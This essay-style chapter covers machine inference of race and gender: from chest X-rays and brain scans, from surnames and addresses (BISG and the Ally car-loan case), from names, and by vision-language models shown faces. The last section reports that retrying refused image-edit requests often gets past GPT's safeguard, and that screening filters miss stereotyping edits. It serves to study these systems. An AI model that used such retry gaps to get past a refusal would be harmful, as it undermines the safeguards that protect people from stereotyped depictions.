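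The researchers then degraded the pictures. One filter removed fine detail and kept gradual changes in brightness, and another removed the gradual changes and kept the fine detail. Networks trained on the second kind of picture still predicted race well when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the pictures as X-rays. Shrinking a scan to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even a grid of 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than guessing. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases the networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole, so the information was not in any one place.

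Gichoya and colleagues based their claim that radiologists cannot predict race from X-rays on what radiologists commonly believe. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared radiologists directly with a model trained on X-rays and text, and found that the model held significantly more information about race than radiologists could get from the scans.

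### Body size, disease and bone

Racial groups in America differ on average in body size, bone density and rates of some diseases, so Gichoya and colleagues checked whether the software could be relying on these differences. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and patients' diagnoses did so with an AUC of at most 0.61. Breast density and age together reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms themselves. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. When the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the chest X-rays to hide the bones, the AUC was still 0.94 or higher, though they could not check whether some bone remained visible.

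One result fits less well. A model trained on scans in which every race had the same mix of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding many scans, so having less training data may explain part of the drop.

The study's abstract says the detection is "not due to proxies", which is too strong, because many weak cues can add up. Suppose each of n independent features follows bell curves of equal width and predicts race with an AUC of A. Together they give

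AUC = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. One feature as weak as body-mass index has A = 0.55, and Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.126. A hundred such features would give Φ(1.26), or 0.90, and 250 would give 0.98. Removing any one of the 250 would make no visible difference. Real features overlap, so more of them would be needed, but testing explanations one at a time cannot exclude this one. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

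### From prediction to biology

The results invite a short argument:

1. Software can predict people's race from scans of their bodies.
2. So the bodies of people of different races differ.
3. So race is a biological category.

Step 1 is true of the people in the study, whom American hospitals had recorded as Asian, Black or white. The researchers left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded them in different ways, and Native Americans because there were too few. Marisol, the Dominican New Yorker who ticks "Hispanic", would not have been in the test. Leaving out people near the borders of the categories makes any classifier look better, as Khan and Fu's results for Ethiopian and Filipino faces suggest.

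A scan contains traces of how hospital staff took it as well as the patient's body, which the inference from step 1 to step 2 overlooks. Staff usually X-ray patients from behind if they can stand, and from the front if they are too ill to stand. The view from the front makes the heart look larger. If Black and white patients differ in how often they get each view, the view carries information about race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that such technical factors influence the prediction. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues that identified race using only the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without any information about shapes. Those counts could reflect the machine's settings, the patient's tissue or both.

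Gichoya and colleagues found that their networks could predict race at hospitals they had not been trained on, and also when all the scans came from one hospital or one type of equipment. These results rule out the quirks of a single hospital as the main explanation, but they don't rule out practices that American hospitals share.

Studies of heart scans suggest that models predict race from something other than the heart's own anatomy. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos and found that models predicting age and sex worked at a second institution, whereas race prediction was less accurate and did not transfer well. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 white people in Britain, matched for age and sex and scanned on one machine. Software told the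 two groups apart 96% of the time from the full image, but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when the researchers cropped it to the heart. When they blurred only the heart, the software was still right 91% of the time. It seemed to be using fat under the skin and image artefacts, such as faint echoes of the skin and fat layers. The machine and the body produce those echoes together, so what the software detects cannot always be attributed to just one of them.

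The best evidence that models can predict race from anatomy comes from brain scans. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) split each scan into a version that kept the brain's structure and a list of numbers that described the contrast, which depends on the scanner and its settings. They trained classifiers on one dataset to tell Black from white participants, then tested them on another. Classifiers that used structure had an accuracy, averaged over the two races, of 82% to 99%, depending on the datasets, while those that used contrast had an accuracy of 50% (chance) to 70%. The structural version still held some information about the scanner, and the three datasets had only 419 Black participants in total. Even so, the results show that race prediction from scans cannot always be explained by the scanner.

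*RadDiff* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite about chest X-rays, that "non-biological confounders" largely drive race prediction. It used AI to describe how scans of white and Asian patients differed, and found, for example, more large hiatal hernias and more implanted ports in the white group. But hernias are biological, and a difference between two groups of scans does not show that the classifier used it.

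Step 2 therefore holds for some scans, as a claim about averages. It does not yet explain why the bodies differ. Diet, work, pollution and medical care also affect the body, and all of them vary with race in the United States.

### A correlate of a label and what makes it apply

Even if all the differences were anatomical, and even inherited, Step 3 would not follow. Software could probably learn to recognise retired coal miners from chest X-rays, because coal dust scars the lungs. But people are retired miners because they once had the job, including those whose lungs are clear. Likewise, nobody thinks that a pulse rate makes a person Black, although *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from their vital signs alone.

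The rules for assigning race can change without any change in a person's body or chest X-ray. For example, the 2024 revision of the American racial categories changed the official race of Egyptian Americans. In the Boston records, a patient's recorded race can even vary between hospital admissions, so later researchers used the most frequent value.

Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, measured the background colour of the retina, a plainly biological trait, in 44,320 people in Britain. The score was associated with variants at 20 places in the genome, 17 of them already linked to the colour of hair, skin or eyes. The average score differed strongly between ethnic groups, but every group had members in every fifth of the scale, except that no Chinese participants were in the lightest fifth. The score alone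 therefore could not reveal anyone's ethnicity. According to the study's full title, this "shows ethnicity is not biology". Overlap in one trait doesn't show that, because software can separate groups by combining many overlapping traits. A better reason for the claim is that a white participant with an unusually dark retina is still white.

The X-ray results cannot decide between biological race and Haslanger's account, because both predict them. A defender of biological race can reply that the claim was never about a single trait. On the modest view that races are overlapping populations, X-rays should differ slightly in hundreds of ways. Haslanger's account also predicts these differences. If a society sorts people by features it takes as signs of ancestry, the people in each group will tend to share ancestry, and so to resemble one another in other ways.

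A more useful test would include people who have similar ancestry but report different races. For example, two women might have the same mix of West African and European ancestors, but one calls herself Black and the other, raised in another country, calls herself white. If the software labelled both Black, it would be tracking ancestry or physique rather than the race they report. Gichoya and colleagues used self-reported race and no genetic data, so their study can't show which of these their software tracked. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a paper on tissue slides, describes self-reported race as an imperfect proxy for ancestry that also captures social and environmental factors and differences in care.

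### Race as a shortcut to a diagnosis

The worry is about software that looks for disease in X-rays and also picks up race. Hospitals have little reason to buy software that guesses race, since they can ask the patient. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already reported, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), that disease-detecting models wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often when the patients were Black, Hispanic, female, young or insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. Emory University (2022) quoted Gichoya as warning that radiologists would be unable to tell if a model made race-specific errors, because they cannot see what the model detects in the images.

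Here is how such a shortcut could work. Suppose a hospital's records show pneumonia on 20% of white patients' scans but only 10% of Black patients', because its doctors missed half of the cases in Black patients. A new scan shows a shadow that is four times as common with pneumonia as without it. A model that has learned the recorded rates multiplies the odds by four:

white patient: 0.20/0.80 × 4 = 1.00, a probability of 50%

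Black patient: 0.10/0.90 × 4 = 0.44, a probability of 31%

If the software raises an alarm at 40%, it flags the white patient and not the Black patient, although their lungs look the same. Training on biased records has turned the doctors' past mistakes into the model's rule. (If the true rates really differed, using race could make the model more accurate on average, which is one reason that removing it is not always right.)

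A network that can be trained to detect race from X-rays does not necessarily use race when trained to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and measured how well a simple classifier could extract race from its internal numbers. The AUC was 0.64, far below the 0.98 that networks reach when trained to detect race. They also describe *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, in which Glocker and colleagues found that diagnostic models held about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. Gaps in diagnosis between races tended to disappear after Glocker and colleagues controlled for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

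Larger, general-purpose models may be worse. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, Glocker and colleagues found that one such model was 10.7% to 11.6% worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients than its average across groups. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) adds that the features the model used to detect disease differed significantly between Asian and Black patients.

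The strongest evidence that encoding race matters comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays and tested whether models that encoded race, age or sex more strongly also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race and missed fluid around the lungs, so differences in encoding account for about half of the variation in that gap. It was 0.82 for age and scans wrongly called healthy. A correlation across models does not prove that the encoding caused the gaps, but it would be expected if it did.

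In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (August 2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at the Boston and Stanford hospitals. Within each race, they measured how well each model ranked patients with a disease above those without it, and found no significant difference between races for any model at either hospital. False alarm rates did differ between races. In Boston the difference was significant for 107 models, and the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy scans. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed diagnoses. The pattern appeared even when the part of the model that turns an image into numbers had random weights, and balancing the races in the training data did not remove it.

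These models may still take shortcuts. In the pneumonia example, the model multiplies every white patient's odds by the same extra factor. This changes who crosses the 40% line but not the ranking within each race, which is the pattern Lotfinia and colleagues found. Differences in age or in how ill the patients are could also produce this pattern, and the study does not identify the cause. The study also does not show that the rankings are equally good, because in Boston its test would typically have missed a gap in AUC of up to about 0.08.

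### Whether removing the signal helps

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that anyone could make a medical model "colorblind", because information about race is spread so widely through the images. Later researchers have reduced how much of that information models encode. Yang and colleagues tested one method that trains a second network to predict the patient's race from the medical model's internal numbers, and trains the medical model to make those predictions fail. At the hospital that supplied the training data, methods like this closed much of the gap between racial groups with little loss of accuracy, but fairer models often gave less reliable probabilities.

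The improvement did not reliably carry over to new hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere. Choosing the model that encoded the least about patients' demographics worked better in new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Little of this evidence concerns race, because only one of the five outside collections, Stanford's, records it. The rest concerns age and sex. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough.

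Simple changes to the images can also help. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that randomly altering the training images makes race harder to detect and the diagnoses fairer. Sutariya and Petersen cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs. On the Stanford scans, which the network had not seen in training, cropping reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between races fell from 0.078 to 0.068. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them reduced the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but it made the diagnoses worse and did not narrow the gap, which was 0.079.

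If the gaps arise mainly at the alarm threshold, a hospital could instead give patients equally good care by setting a different threshold for each race, but it would then have to treat patients differently by race. Lotter avoided this by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from behind, which reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between races.

### What critics of facial analysis have to concede

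Software can predict patients' self-reported race from these scans using information that doctors cannot see. Critics can therefore no longer say that software only ever reproduces what annotators think they see. Hanna and colleagues' point that computer vision can use only visible features also needs correcting, because an image can contain information that people cannot see. The argument that software cannot predict race because race is a social construct is also wrong.

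The more careful argument still holds. A scan does not make anyone Black or white, and good performance on one set of labels in American hospitals does not show that the software would work for another country's categories or for photographs of faces. Even with an AUC of 0.98, the software can mislabel many individuals. Black patients make up about 7% of the Asian, Black and white patients in the Stanford collection. By the same bell-curve calculation used for the dating photographs, slightly more than half of the patients the software labels Black would not be Black.

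The X-ray findings also strengthen the auditors' case for recording race, because a model can detect race from the images without being given it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections include self-reported race wherever possible.

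## Guessing race and gender from names and addresses

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids American auto lenders to ask borrowers about their race, so they cannot follow the advice to record it. The Act also forbids them to discriminate by race. To check whether they do, regulators and lenders have estimated each borrower's race from the surname and address, which every loan application includes.

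### Surname and neighbourhood

The usual method of guessing race from names and addresses is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues proposed in 2009 and tested on health insurance records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises consumer lending, adopted it and published the details in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

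BISG starts from a census list of 151,671 surnames, which gives the percentage of people with each name who belong to each racial group. Of the people named Smith, for example, 73% are white and 22% are Black. The second ingredient is the share of each group's national population that lives in the borrower's area, ideally a unit smaller than a zip code. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

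The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". After multiplying the two numbers for each race, the user divides each product by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. Here is an invented borrower:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Residents of this area per 100,000 members of the group nationwide | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Product | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
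| Probability | 32% | 63% | 5% |

Going by the surname alone, this borrower is probably white. The address makes it more likely that the borrower is Black.

The formula assumes that, within a race, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. If Black people with this surname are only half as likely as other Black people to live in the area, the 8 should be a 4, and the borrower is equally likely to be white or Black, at 46% each. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), Greengard and Gelman have analysed the bias this assumption introduces and proposed reducing it with state voter files, which show surnames and locations together.

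The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants, whose race lenders do record. BISG's AUC for identifying Black applicants was 0.95, compared with 0.90 using the address alone and 0.87 using the surname alone. Its AUC for American Indians and Alaska Natives was only 0.68. BISG gave 21 applicants at least a 50% chance of belonging to that group, but only three had said they did.

A high AUC shows that BISG ranks people well, but its probabilities can still be too high. Its probabilities put the share of Black applicants at 7.5%, while 6.2% of applicants had said they were Black. Among applicants with a 40% to 50% probability of being Black, only 33% were. The agency attributed this to the census data, which describe the whole population, while mortgage applicants are whiter than the population.

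### The Ally settlement

The best-known use of BISG was against Ally, one of the largest car lenders in the United States. Ally bought loans from more than 12,000 car dealers. It set a minimum interest rate for each borrower based on risk, and let the dealer add a markup of up to 2.5 percentage points and profit from it. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), Black borrowers paid an average of 0.29 percentage points more in markup than similar white borrowers, which came to more than $300 over the life of the loan. The gap was 0.20 points for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers.

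Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB called this the federal government's largest settlement over discrimination in car loans. The case relied on disparate impact, a doctrine under which a policy can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that.

The industry disputed the statistics. In *Fair Lending*, a study commissioned by a lenders' association, Baines and Courchane (2014) analyzed 8.2 million car loans and concluded that BISG was biased and that regulators had probably overstated the disparities. A Republican staff report for the House Financial Services Committee (2015) repeated one of their main findings, that BISG put the Black share of a pool of applicants at 11% when the true share was 7.8%.

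The CFPB argued in a draft reply that the overcount might be smaller for car loans, because car buyers are more like the general population than mortgage applicants are. The staff report countered that 19% of Black households own no vehicle, compared with 6.8% of white households, and that the agency had itself used mortgage data to show that BISG was accurate. Both points are fair, but neither side had car loan data in which borrowers reported their own race, which would have settled the question.

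But counting too many Black borrowers does not by itself exaggerate the total harm. Suppose 78 borrowers are Black and each pays $300 more than a typical white borrower, for a total of $23,400. If a regulator mistakenly counts 32 typical white borrowers as Black too, the average gap for the 110 people falls to about $213, but the total is still $23,400. To show that the total was too high, the critics needed evidence that the mistakes were related to the markups people paid.

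They also objected that a lender's loans can show an ethnic gap in markups even if each dealer treats all its customers alike and the lender has perfect records of ethnicity instead of BISG estimates. For example, one dealer might have mostly Hispanic customers and add 2.5 points to every loan but sell its cars for less, while another has mostly white customers and adds nothing. A lender that buys loans from both will show a large gap. The House Financial Services Committee report quotes an internal CFPB memo about three other lenders, in which the gaps for Black and Hispanic borrowers fell by about half after analysts controlled for credit tier, the length of the loan and whether the car was new. In Ally's case, the regulators said they had considered the company's alternative explanations and found too little evidence that these reflected legitimate business needs.

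### How guessing race distorts a gap

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when mistakes about race exaggerate a disparity. In their example, a town has two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. The rich one has 70 members of an advantaged group (white, say) and 30 of a disadvantaged group (Black). The numbers are reversed in the poor one. A lender that looks only at income approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so 70% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants get loans, a gap of 40 percentage points.

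An analyst who knows only the addresses might assign everyone to their most likely race. All the approved applicants then count as white and all the rejected ones as Black, so the gap in approval rates appears to be 100 points. Chen and colleagues instead propose weighting each applicant by the probability of each race. A resident of the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a white applicant and 0.3 of a Black one, and the method gives the correct gap in this example.

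Weighting does not always work. Suppose another lender ignores income and approves 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants in both neighbourhoods. The true gap is again 40 points, but every method that worked for the first lender fails for the second:

| Method | Lender that looks only at income | Lender that looks only at race |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 | 40 |
| Assign everyone to the likeliest race | 100 | 16 |
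| Weight by probability | 40 | 6 |
| Regression on probability | 250 | 40 |

The last method fits a straight line relating the approval rate to the probability of being Black. For the first lender, the approval rate falls by 100 percentage points as the probability rises from 30% to 70%. Extending the line from 0% to 100% gives an impossible gap of 250 points. A similar exaggeration would be much harder to notice with interest rates.

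Weighting works if race makes no difference between neighbours, so it conceals a lender's racial discrimination between neighbours. Regression works if the neighbourhood makes no difference between people of the same race. An analyst therefore has to know something about why the gap exists before choosing how to measure it.

Chen and colleagues also tried the first two methods on about 17 million real mortgage applications, using only the census tract to estimate race. Assigning people to a race overestimated the gaps in approval, especially with a stricter cut-off, while weighting underestimated them.

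These results do not settle who was right about Ally. According to the consent order, the regulators used the probabilities "directly" in their models instead of assigning each borrower to a race. If those models were regressions, their estimates would be about right when dealers charged people more because of their race, but too high when dealers in Black neighbourhoods charged everyone more. The industry's study found that using the probabilities directly also overestimates disparities, according to WardsAuto's *Study Challenges Government Lending Disparity Allegations*.

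A newer method by McCartan and Fisher uses surnames to get around part of this problem. In effect, it compares people in the same place whose surnames suggest different races. It assumes that surnames are related to the outcome only through race. In a test on North Carolina voters, whose race is on file, the method reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption would fail if a dealer charged customers more for having a Spanish surname, whatever their ethnicity.

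### Names checked against self-reports

Researchers also infer gender and race from names alone, for instance to count how many scientific authors are women. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, checked eight tools that do this against what people said about themselves. They emailed a survey to nearly 140,000 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication, and 19,924 took part.

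The most popular tool for guessing gender from names, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6% of the people it labelled. It was wrong 3.5 times as often about women as about men, and always wrong about non-binary people because it has only two labels. The error rate for transgender people was 57%, but 92% of those errors were about people who were also non-binary. The error rate for transgender men was 8%.

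| Group | Wrong gender label |
|---|---|
| Everyone labelled | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

The rate is high for Chinese women because some men's and women's names become identical when written in the Latin alphabet. 张伟 is a man's name and 张薇 a woman's, but both become "Zhang Wei", and no amount of extra data can recover the distinction from that spelling. The same is true of English names that men and women share. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, a tool that labels every Leslie a woman will be wrong about the other 23%. Raising the tools' confidence threshold to 99% did not remove the large differences between groups.

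The race tools did worse. The best of them was wrong about 14% of people, even though Lockhart and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the races a person had chosen. It was wrong less than 10% of the time about white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese people, but between 55% and 80% of the time about Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African people. Because of slavery, many Black Americans have the same surnames as white Americans, so the most likely race for their name is often white. These figures don't measure the accuracy of BISG, which also uses addresses.

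The error rate also differed by social class, between scholars with a parent who had a PhD and those whose parents had not gone to college. The difference was in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, although Lockhart and colleagues contradict themselves about which direction applied to which group. Researchers who used the tool to compare Black scholars from different class backgrounds would miss more people from one background than the other, and might mistake this for a difference in their careers.

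Only 14% of the authors replied, and social scientists are not typical of the wider population, so the overall error rates may not hold elsewhere. Lockhart and colleagues think the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, are more likely to apply in other settings.

### What a name can measure

Parents usually choose a child's name before the child can tell anyone their gender identity. The gender associated with a name also varies by place, since most people called Andrea are men in Italy and women in the United States. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that names have poor construct validity as measures of identity. Names are more defensible as measures of how others perceive a person, because an employer or editor who sees only a name has nothing else to go on.

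Lockhart and colleagues describe a study in which Peng and others used names to examine whether journals treat authors with East Asian names worse than authors with British ones. Names were the right thing to record because an editor prejudiced against East Asian names would react to them whether or not the author was East Asian. To find out how many East Asian authors a journal had published, the researchers would need to ask the authors themselves.

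Gautam and colleagues criticise research on computational linguistics that used first names both to count women among authors and to explain how often authors were cited. The second use depends on the gender that readers infer, and readers who know an author personally may not infer it from the name. Studies of perception also need checking, because a name that suggests a woman to American readers may not suggest any gender to Chinese readers.

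### Totals and individuals

Lockhart and colleagues accept estimates of totals if researchers check them against a survey of the same population. Gautam and colleagues reject conclusions about real people's identities that researchers inferred from names without asking those people. This stricter rule seems right for labels on individuals, but too strict for totals whose error researchers have measured.

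Suppose a survey shows that a tool labels 93% of women and 2% of men as women, which is close to the results for genderize.io. If L is the share of authors labelled women, the true share W in a population of women and men is

W = (L − 0.02) / (0.93 − 0.02)

When the tool labels 47.5% of a journal's authors as women, the corrected share is 50%. The correction doesn't require identifying which authors were mislabelled, but it must be derived from a population similar to the one it is applied to. If the journal's authors were all Chinese and half were women, the tool would label only 35% as women, and the formula would raise this only to 36%.

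Probabilities also give more accurate totals than labels. About 528,000 of the Smiths in the 2000 census were Black. A tool that assigns each Smith the most likely race labels every Smith white, while adding up the probabilities gives the right number of Black Smiths without identifying them.

The Ally settlement required inferences about both groups and individuals. Estimating the gap in markups needed only group averages, but paying damages meant deciding which borrowers would get money. No probability cut-off does this well. In the CFPB's mortgage data, 89% of the applicants with at least an 80% estimated probability of being Black were Black, but this group included only 39% of all Black applicants. A lower cut-off would include more Black applicants, but also more people who were not Black. Baines and Courchane wanted proof that anyone who received money belonged to a protected group.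 Someone can trust the estimated gap and still accept a version of this demand, such as asking borrowers to state their race when they file a claim.

A regulator can therefore use BISG to decide whether to investigate a lender, provided the conclusion holds under different ways of handling the probabilities. But it is a poor basis for telling a particular borrower that they were overcharged because they are Black.

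### Ordinary text

Some of the tools that Lockhart and colleagues tested can use a Twitter biography as well as a name. A large language model can guess a writer's gender, age or ethnicity without a name, from a few paragraphs on an unrelated topic.

When a writer states the trait, the model only has to read it. Otherwise the model relies on clues whose meaning, like that of names, depends on the setting. Someone who mentions "my husband" is probably a woman on a general forum but probably a man on a forum for gay men. Dialect and slang are weaker clues because people pick them up from friends and change them for different readers.

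Anyone can check a BISG probability by looking up the surname and the area in the census tables and repeating the calculation. A language model's guess cannot be checked this way, and the model's explanation may not describe how it produced the guess. The only way to learn its error rate is to compare its guesses with what the writers say about themselves, separately for each group and each kind of text. Gautam and colleagues consider it acceptable to study which traits a model associates with a name, because the association is a fact about the model. Studying these associations is different from treating them as facts about the person with the name.

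### US regulators in 2026

The CFPB has since given up the legal theory behind the Ally case. On 22 April 2026 it published a rule, effective 21 July, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule removed the "effects test", which had been in the regulation since 1977. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the change to an executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to stop using disparate impact.

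Husch Blackwell lists three major changes, and none is a ban on estimating race. But BISG was most useful for finding unintended gaps, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) says the agency will no longer rely on certain tools for identifying "unintended bias". A case like Ally's would now need evidence of intentional discrimination. In 2013 the CFPB's own lawyers thought disparate impact was the stronger argument, according to a draft memo in the House staff report.

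The agency acted on a new reading of the law, not on BISG's error rates, so even perfect data on borrowers' race would not have brought disparate impact back. Lenders may still have reasons to estimate race, because the federal housing discrimination law and state disparate impact laws are unchanged, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have kept strict rules. States or consumer groups were likely to challenge the federal change in court, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

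## Chatbots and image generators that read faces

Users can show a photograph to the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and ask about the person in it. These models were not designed specifically to infer gender or race, unlike Amazon's gender classifier and BISG, which statisticians designed to output probabilities of race.

Researchers call such a system a vision-language model. It cuts a picture into small patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes these vectors together with the words of the user's question. It then writes an answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. Because it can draw on a full vocabulary instead of two classes, it can write "a woman in a red coat", "a person in a red coat" or "I can't tell". It therefore doesn't have to mislabel every non-binary person, as a two-label classifier does. Developers train these models largely on pictures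 that appear online with captions or other text. The ground truth for "woman" or "Black" is then whatever many different people wrote alongside those pictures, which is even harder to trace than the labels in a face dataset.

A model that doesn't mention a person's gender may still encode it. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal numbers, using 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible. The classifier identified gender with up to 97% accuracy. Information like this can influence an answer that never mentions gender, such as a recommendation on whom to hire.

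### What OpenAI's documents cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its highest principles rule out using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, and commit the company to protecting people's privacy. An alarm triggered by Uyghur faces would clearly violate these principles, but it is much less clear how they apply to a user who asks about the race of someone in a holiday photograph.

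The document also ranks instructions. No developer or user can override a "root" rule, but either can override a "guideline", sometimes implicitly. If silence about a stranger's gender were a guideline rather than a root rule, the maker of an app for blind people could get the model to give fuller descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises. That could apply to questions that assume sexual orientation is visible in a face.

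OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists "ungrounded inference", meaning conclusions about a person that the input does not support, among the risks OpenAI evaluated. The image tests in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but not guesses about race, gender or sexual orientation. The card also reports a test with more than 600 prompts in which the user has a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley. The test found very little difference in harmful stereotyping. A similar test with photographs would show whether the model treats people differently because of their faces.

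Outside researchers have run tests closer to this, and theirs include Google's and Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's.

### Refusing to guess but agreeing to edit

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, October 2026) compared two models' answers to questions about faces with the pictures the models produced on request. The models were Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini ("Gemini" and "GPT" below). The researchers used 1,002 AI-generated faces because they did not think it right to alter real people's photographs in this way.

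In one test, the researchers showed the models 150 of the faces and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused to answer, usually on the ground that a photograph cannot show this. When the researchers showed two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%. One refusal still partly answered the question by adding that the second picture had "some features often associated with the LGBTQ community".

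In the main test, the researchers made eight edit requests per face, each asking the model to make the person look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian and also gay or straight. In a pilot, the models had sometimes added a romantic partner or a rainbow pin, so the final prompt forbade extra people, flags and symbols.

Gemini refused five of the 8,016 requests, while GPT refused 1,896, or 24%. GPT refused more often for "gay" than for "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic than for Black or White. The 24% includes only requests that still failed after five tries, and GPT often refused a request on one try and carried it out on another. A model that refused at random half the time would refuse five times in a row only 3% of the time, so this kind of safeguard mainly stops people who don't keep trying.

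Real faces got no more protection. In a small check with 100 photographs from FairFace, Gemini refused 2.75% of the requests and GPT 21.25%.

Different safeguards may explain why a system refuses the question but accepts the edit. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a later image model, describes classifiers that screen a request before it reaches the image model and another model that checks input and output images. A filter for nudity or violence will not flag a portrait in which the model has changed someone's haircut to make them look "gay".

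### What the edits show about the models

Next, the researchers trained separate neural networks to tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones. As a control, they divided the edits made under one instruction into two sets and trained networks to tell those sets apart. The table gives the percentage of edits that two types of network classified correctly. It includes Qwen, a model with downloadable weights, which refused none of the requests.

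| Sets compared | Gemini | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Straight" and other "straight" edits | 50–52 | 51 | 48–51 |
| "Gay" and other "gay" edits | 50–53 | 50–52 | 51 |
| "Gay" and "straight" edits | 83–84 | 87–88 | 84–90 |

Both kinds of edit started from the same synthetic faces, which have no sexual orientation. If the word "gay" had made no consistent difference, the networks would have been right about half the time, as they were in the control. So each model associates "gay" and "straight" with different appearances. GPT's figures may be inflated, because it refused some combinations of race and orientation more than others. Its "gay" and "straight" sets may therefore differ in racial mix, which could help a network tell them apart. Gemini refused almost nothing, so its 83–84% doesn't have this problem.

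Even a simple stereotype can produce high separability. Suppose a model gave a broad smile to 80% of its "gay" edits and 10% of its "straight" ones, and changed nothing else. A network using only smiles would be right 85% of the time. GPT's "gay" edits did have wider and more open mouths. Accuracy on GPT's edits fell to 72% among pictures with a neutral expression, so expression accounts for only part of the difference. Hair mattered too, about twice as much in female-looking faces as in male-looking ones.

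The labels are only the instructions that the researchers typed, so none of this is evidence about how gay people look. A network trained on these edits and used on real photographs would pick out people who resemble the image models' depictions of gay people.

Models can also reproduce the stereotypes in text. The researchers asked the models to imagine the person in each picture as a character in a novel, without revealing how they had made the picture. In the 28,472 sketches, jobs in fashion and theatre were more common for the "gay" edits, and contact sports such as soccer were more common for the "straight" ones. A model that won't label a man as gay may therefore still describe him in stereotyped terms, for example as a jewellery designer.

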